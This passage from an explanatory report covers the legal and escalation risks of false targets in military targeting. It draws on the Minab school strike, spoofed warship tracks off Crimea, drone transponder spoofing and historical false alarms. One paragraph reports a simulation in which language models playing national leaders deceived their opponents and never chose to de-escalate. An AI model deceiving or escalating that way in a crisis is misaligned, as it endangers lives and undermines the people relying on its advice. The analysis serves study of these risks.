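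When a person approves the strike, the adversary has deceived that person as well as the machine. Kwik, writing for the Lieber Institute, asks whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the compromised advice, and whether the adversary could foresee that they would. An operator who had a clear picture of balconies and washing lines could hardly claim to have mistaken the building for a depot. An operator who had only a symbol on a map has a better excuse, but that excuse does not extend to the force that gave them nothing else to check.

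Article 52 of the Protocol also requires attackers to presume that a house or school is not serving a military purpose if there is doubt. There is clearly doubt when a detector labels a building as a depot but a person would call it a block of flats.

### When a mistaken belief excuses

IHL doesn't require commanders to be right every time. According to Just Security, the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. Just Security's own analysis is stricter. It treats the rule of distinction as objective, so a strike aimed at a civilian building breaks the rule on its face, and an honest belief mainly affects how much blame someone deserves.

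Honestly believing that a target is military does not by itself satisfy the duty to verify it. Suppose two commanders each strike a house that their software has labelled as a depot. Both believe the label, and both have a recent picture, a second source and an hour to check. The first checks the picture and the second source, and both support the label. The second commander looks at neither, and is the only one who has failed to do everything feasible. The CCDCOE analysis reaches a similar result for a state that fires at a civilian neighbourhood because of bad intelligence. A simple error of judgement is not a breach, but a state that had the means to identify the target and didn't use them can be in breach even if it honestly believed the target was military.

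An enemy's deception makes it harder to establish what caused a mistaken strike. In one of the CCDCOE's cases, a state carelessly aims a missile at civilians, and the other side, unaware of the mistake, hacks the missile and steers it towards civilians as well. The second side's act causes the deaths. The limited legal writing on this suggests that carelessness without harmful results may not breach the duty to take precautions, so the first state might escape responsibility. A deployer that skipped its checks and was fooled by a banner has a weaker argument for escaping responsibility. Its carelessness and the deception both contributed to the strike, because a proper check would have exposed the banner and prevented it.

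### The legal assessments of Minab

The Minab strike shows how lawyers judge an attack based on false information, although nobody has alleged deception there. The US military's own records wrongly listed a school as part of a naval base.

Just Security finds two likely breaches. The school was a civilian building, so striking it broke the rule of distinction. Officers also appear to have relied on data that was years out of date, even though the site was fixed and public satellite images showed its new use. Just Security finds this hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible" to verify the target. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* also concludes that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions.

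If officers could see the result of the first hit, they should have reassessed the target before releasing a second missile. Just Security considers it a serious concern in itself if they had programmed the missiles in advance with no chance to reassess.

The lawyers disagree more about whether anyone committed a war crime. Just Security argues that the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that an error in an old database falls well short of that. It says a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law is more realistic, because prosecutors would have to prove only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. It also says commanders probably would not be liable for their subordinates' crimes, because they must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information. But the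 Rome Statute applies that standard to civilian superiors. Military commanders can be liable if they only should have known of a crime committed by someone under their command.

Marta Bo of the Asser Institute agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She finds the failure at Minab so obvious that the people who chose the target could hardly deny having accepted the risk. The disagreement comes partly from which law is applied. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the Rome Statute's general rule requires more.

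Bo also considers what would follow if software had supplied the old data. Targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag old information, so in her view failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. If she is right, a deployer deceived by a false record could not defend itself by saying that the software had presented the record as current.

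The most serious conclusion came in September 2026, when the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as YAC News reports. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission applied it both to who carried out the strike and to whether the strike was a crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* accordingly describes the war crimes as possible.

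A precise strike on one building can be indiscriminate, because the term covers any attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, however accurate the missile. The same mission had used different words about an Israeli air strike on Tehran's Evin prison in 2025, which it found to be the war crime of "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object", according to Arab News' *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*. The contrast suggests that the mission did not find that the Americans knew they were aiming at a school, and that it still refused to treat their mistake as an excuse.

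The mission had to judge that mistake without hearing from the people who made it. It wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). An American account of which checks took place and what they showed might have strengthened or weakened the finding.

If an enemy had planted the false record, the United States would still have had much the same duty to catch the error, though it would have had a better explanation for it. The playground and the public entrances would still have been visible, so the lawyers who found a failure to verify would probably have reached the same conclusion. The enemy would also have been responsible, since it would have knowingly directed a weapon at a target of its choice. A planted record for an ordinary warehouse would be a harder case. If recent pictures showed nothing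 unusual and no other source contradicted the record, the deployer could reasonably say that it had done everything feasible, and responsibility would fall mainly on the enemy.

States must investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and Just Security notes that US military rules also require this. Bo warns that AI systems can be difficult to audit and recommends logs that nobody can alter. Without such logs, a deployer could not prove that an enemy had deceived it or that it had checked the target properly.

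## Could a false target start or widen a war?

A state whose people die in a strike may respond within hours, while courts may take years to decide who was at fault. If the state retaliates for a mistake, or against the wrong country, one false target could start a war or draw new countries into one. There is no publicly known case of an enemy starting or widening a war by planting a false target. The closest is a series of faked warship movements in 2020 and 2021, one of which came days before a real confrontation off Crimea.

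### Warships that were somewhere else

In February 2021, ship-tracking websites showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, investigated the tracks and describes his method in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. AIS messages carry technical information besides a ship's position, and in the false Swedish tracks this information had a distinctive pattern. Bergman searched a global archive for that pattern and found it in tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, dating from August 2020 to July 2021.

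He then compared the tracks with satellite images taken at the same times. Suitable images existed for 15 vessels from seven countries, and all of them showed empty sea at the reported position. When the same ships were broadcasting normally, the images always showed a ship in the right place, so the satellites would have shown the ships if they had been there. The other vessels' tracks are still only suspected to be false, in many cases because no satellite passed over at the right time.

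Some tracks were also physically impossible. One showed the US survey ship Bruce C. Heezen entering the Baltic on 23 September 2020, but four days later a genuine signal placed it off Virginia. The crossing is roughly 3,500 nautical miles, so the ship would have had to average about 36 knots, more than twice its top speed.

On 18 June 2021 the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen docked in Odessa. That night the tracking site MarineTraffic showed both ships approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Bateman reports in *HMS Defender* that a live webcam showed them still in Odessa, about 300 km away. According to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*, the data came from a receiver near Odessa. Shore receivers normally reach about 60 miles at most, so this one should not have picked up a ship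 off Sevastopol. On 29 June the destroyer USS Ross likewise appeared five miles off Crimea while a webcam showed it in Odessa.

The real confrontation came between these two incidents, on 23 June, when Defender left Odessa and sailed about 1.8 nautical miles inside the 12-mile zone that Russia claims off Crimea. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, but Britain denied this.

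### Who made the tracks, and why nobody fired

Nobody has established who made the tracks. In RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*, the military analyst Peter Roberts suspects Russia, which may have wanted to cause mischief or build up evidence of hostile intent. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (2021), Todd Humphreys, an expert on navigation signals, also considers Russian disinformation the most likely source but says such a signal is easy to fake. Goward (2021), in *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship*, adds that the NATO crews could have made the tracks themselves, perhaps as a feint, or that an outsider could have made them to cause trouble.

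These arguments rest on motive and ability, which several parties had. Bergman's suspect tracks also include two Russian warships that seemed to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. An outsider could have faked those tracks, or Russia could have done so to look like another victim.

The sources give no reason why no strike followed, but several are likely. Russia watches the approaches to Sevastopol with its own radars and ships, which would have shown no destroyer there. The false data may never have gone out by radio, since someone can feed it straight into a tracking website, as the organiser of a simulated yacht race had done. If Russia made the tracks, it knew they were false. Russia did not hit Defender even when the ship really entered the disputed waters, so a false track on a website was unlikely to provoke a strike.

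Bergman worries more about a real ship that has switched off its AIS. Defender was broadcasting on 23 June. If its AIS had been off, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres, with no harbour webcam to disprove it.

### False ships and aircraft since 2025

On 22 November 2026, an Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan ("Line Breaker") appeared on tracking sites, and by the next day it seemed to have sailed past the US naval blockade of Iran. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that analysts think the ship probably does not exist. It had no International Maritime Organization number, the permanent identifier of a merchant ship, and no recorded voyage before that weekend. The analysts suggest Tehran may have been showing how much it could still complicate the oil trade. Seatrade Maritime's *The rise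 of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz* describes stranger fakes nearby, with names such as Jersey Devil 404. It is not known who made them or why.

A patrol that goes to intercept the fake tanker may find a real ship near the reported position. The fake appeared within days of the United States warning that it could also target ships taking on cargo at sea.

A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2026) reports that a large Chinese military drone has made at least 23 flights since August 2025 while transmitting the codes of other aircraft. On one flight it appeared first as a British Typhoon fighter and later as a Belarusian cargo plane. Analysts doubt that this would fully deceive military radars but think it could waste a defender's time in a conflict. It could also endanger the aircraft whose codes the drone uses. The real cargo plane was once in the air at the same time as the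 drone, and a defender who had learned to treat its code as a trick might shoot at the real plane. According to Liu in the South China Morning Post, Beijing made a similar complaint in 2020, saying that US military aircraft had posed as civilian ones at least 100 times that year.

### A strike on a false threat

A false threat can widen a conflict if an armed unit believes it, the checks fail, the unit fires and the other side hits back. It can also do so if the unit's own government retaliates for an attack that never took place. This happened in August 1964, when two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a night attack by North Vietnamese boats. North Vietnam had attacked one of them two days earlier, so the crews were expecting another attack. They fired for hours at radar and sonar contacts, though historians now generally agree that there were no boats. The senior officer then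 cabled his doubts, blaming freak weather and overeager sonar operators for many of the reports. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam anyway, and three days after the supposed attack Congress authorised him to use force in the region.

Nobody had planted those contacts, so the precedent includes every step except deliberate deception. It is also weaker because Johnson's officials had drafted a resolution on the use of force months earlier. The false report gave them an occasion to act on plans they already had.

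In 1983, by contrast, a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, stopped a false warning from going further. A satellite system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. An adversary faking an attack would try to simulate a more believable number.

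If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of the four steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that one false target leads to retaliation is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If each probability is 20%, the product is 0.16%, or one in 625. An adversary who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 15% chance that at least one leads to retaliation. If an automated response removes the checks, so that *p*₂ is 1, the chance rises to 0.8% for a single attempt and 55% over 100 attempts. These figures are invented, but they show how a chain of failures that is unlikely on any one attempt can still be a serious risk if someone keeps trying.

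### A strike on a protected site or an ally

A false target could start or widen a war if the military using the AI hits a school, an embassy or a friendly force, and the victims' government decides that the strike was deliberate or unforgivable. On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong address, and the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old site. Many Chinese people believed the attack was deliberate, and crowds besieged the US embassy in Beijing. China suspended military contacts with the United States but did not use force.

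A false record has already led one nuclear-armed state to bomb another's embassy by mistake, but the second state did not retaliate with force. It is impossible to tell whether the Minab school strike alone would have led Iran to retaliate, because the strike came on the first day of a war in which Iran had other reasons to shoot back.

Alliances have also survived this kind of mistake. In September 2018 a Syrian missile meant for Israeli jets hit a Russian reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 15 people on board. Russia's defence ministry accused the Israeli pilots of using the aircraft as cover, which Israel denied. Accusing Israel of deception let Russia avoid blaming its ally, whether or not the accusation was true. Russia went on supporting Syria and sent it better air-defence missiles. Kuwait and the United States remained partners after the shootdowns of March 2026.

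### A third party that sets two states against each other

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic" for a nuclear war that a third party provokes between other states, and many thought the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology is making it more plausible, including for non-state groups. The third party must produce evidence that points to the wrong culprit, and the victim must act on it before anyone exposes the deception.

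States have tried similar deceptions without software. In 1954 agents working for Israeli military intelligence planted bombs in American and British-linked buildings in Egypt, hoping to make the country look too unstable for Britain to withdraw its troops. Egyptian police caught them. In 2016 a false report led one nuclear power to threaten another, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. A website invented an Israeli threat to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that his country had them too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the exchange ended there.

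A recent case got further, if Iran's account is true. On 5 March 2026, drones hit an airport in Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan that borders Iran. President Ilham Aliyev blamed Iran and put the army on alert, while Iran called the attack an Israeli "false flag", meaning an attack made to look like someone else's, according to OC Media's *Aliyev mobilises army following Iranian drone attack on Azerbaijan* (2026). Analysts in Baku told Caucasian Knot that they expected diplomatic measures first. OC Media's *Pezeshkian calls Aliyev, denies involvement in drone strike on Azerbaijan* reports that Iran's president called Aliyev three days after the strike to deny involvement, and that cargo crossed the border again the next day, though Azerbaijan still held Iran responsible.

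No public evidence settles who launched the drones. Even if Iran's version is true, the airport was a real target and the deception was about who had attacked it. The two states that the outsider wanted to set against each other did not go to war.

### Restraint after mistaken strikes

States have repeatedly absorbed deadly mistakes, including some by their rivals.

| Event | Deaths | What the victims' state did |
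|---|---|---|
| Israel attacks the US ship Liberty, 1967 | 34 | Accepted an apology and compensation |
| USS Vincennes shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988 | 290 | Sued the United States and later settled |
| US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy, 1999 | 3 | Suspended military contacts, later accepted compensation |
| Syria shoots down a Russian aircraft, 2018 | 15 | Blamed Israel and sent missiles to Syria |
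| A missile lands in Przewodów, Poland, 2022 | 2 | Consulted its allies |

After the missile hit Przewodów, early news reports said Russia had fired it, which could have drawn NATO into the war in Ukraine. Polish and NATO leaders waited, and the next day said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. This fits Roberts's view that escalation "is more deliberate than is usually realised".

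The table covers only accidents or apparent accidents, and in several of them the state that fired soon admitted it. An adversary would choose the moment and the victim to make restraint as hard as possible. Leaders also cannot wait before responding if their weapons fire automatically. Alexander Neill, a security analyst, told Reuters that in highly automated warfare "even milliseconds count". Zatsepina (2026), writing about nuclear decision-making, argues that the speed and opacity of AI could increase misperception and unintended escalation. Her argument is theoretical, and in the historical cases leaders took hours or days to decide whether to retaliate, even when a crew had fired within minutes.

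### War games

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND describe a war game set in a future East Asia where several states have many autonomous weapons. Players signaled resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. A single game can show how states might end up at war, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

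Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) reports a more controlled comparison, in which groups of national-security professionals faced the same crisis, except that the enemy had shot down a crewed aircraft in some games and a drone in others. The groups that lost a drone responded less forcefully. A false target that leads a force to destroy another country's drone may therefore be less likely to start or widen a war than one that leads it to kill a pilot.

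In early 2026, researchers had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each received intelligence assessments and a list of ways to escalate. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, all three deceived their opponents, and none chose to withdraw or de-escalate under acute pressure. Newer models have since replaced them, and armed forces use language models to sort intelligence and suggest targets, not to lead countries. The result is still a reason to be cautious about asking a model how to respond to a suspected attack.

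No published wargame appears to test a planted false target directly. Researchers could give half the teams a real attack and the other half an identical-looking fake, then record how many retaliated before discovering the fake. They could also vary the time available and whether the two sides had a hotline.

### Claims of deception

A state can blame an enemy trick for its own mistake, but it can also use that excuse for a deliberate strike, or deny firing at all. In March 2026 Iran denied attacking Turkey, Cyprus and Azerbaijan, and its foreign ministry spokesman said that some of the reported strikes "may have been staged", according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran denies striking Turkey, Azerbaijan and Cyprus, says 'false flag'* (2026). Iran's military accused the United States and Israel of attacking countries in the region with copies of Iran's Shahed drone, as The Express Tribune's *Iran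 alerts region to US-Israel ‘deceptive, satanic’ drone plot to frame Tehran* reports. The United States does have a drone modelled on the Shahed, called LUCAS, which makes such a deception possible but doesn't show that one took place.

Suppose enemy deception causes 10% of mistaken strikes. If deceived states always say so, and the others falsely claim deception 60% of the time, a claim raises the probability that the state was deceived only from 10% to about 16%. To be believed, a state that really was deceived would have to let outsiders examine its evidence.

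Governments that want a war can also fake an attack. In August 1939, after Hitler had decided to invade Poland, SS men staged an attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz and blamed Poland. Germany invaded the next day. A government could knowingly use a false track like Defender's in the same way, to deceive the public and other states.

### Hotlines, records and joint investigations

Hotlines can stop one side from misreading the other's reaction to a mistake. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty in 1967, US aircraft took off to help the ship, and Washington used its direct line to Moscow to explain where they were going. The message removed a reason for the Soviet Union to respond with force, though the episode does not prove that it would otherwise have done so.

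A hotline helps only if someone uses it in time. Russia and Israel had one in 2018, but Moscow said Israel had given it less than a minute's warning of the air strike. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it, although the two armies had a direct line. Pakistan held its fire during those two days without an explanation from India.

The false warship tracks offer the best evidence for keeping sensor records. Bergman learned of the Swedish case in 2021 but could trace the same pattern back to August 2020 because companies had stored the AIS data and the European Space Agency had published its satellite images. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) also used a satellite image to show that the tanker Skipper was not at its reported position in July 2025, though in that case the operators were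 hiding a real ship. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) describes a public tool that has stored AIS data since December 2025 and automatically flags possible false tracks. Military radar and targeting records are harder to share because they can reveal what a sensor can detect.

Even shared records may not persuade a hostile government. Days after the Russian aircraft went down in 2018, the head of Israel's air force flew to Moscow with his service's account of the flight data, but Russia's defence ministry kept blaming Israel. In 2010, a team from several countries concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the South Korean warship Cheonan. North Korea rejected the finding, and China and Russia did not endorse it. The team had no members from North Korea or countries friendly to it, which may have made its report easier to dismiss.

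Joint investigations by the two sides of a dispute are rarer. Pakistan asked for one after the stray missile in 2022, but India held its own inquiry and dismissed three officers. Iran also chose an internal inquiry into the Nakhchivan strike and, according to Vesti.az in July 2026, planned to present the results to Azerbaijan and Turkey. APA's *Iraq accepts Iran's joint-probe request on drone launchers* (2026) reports that in September Iraq accepted Iran's request for a joint investigation of drone launchers found near their border. If the two governments publish the launchers' serial numbers and flight data, other states could check the conclusion for themselves.
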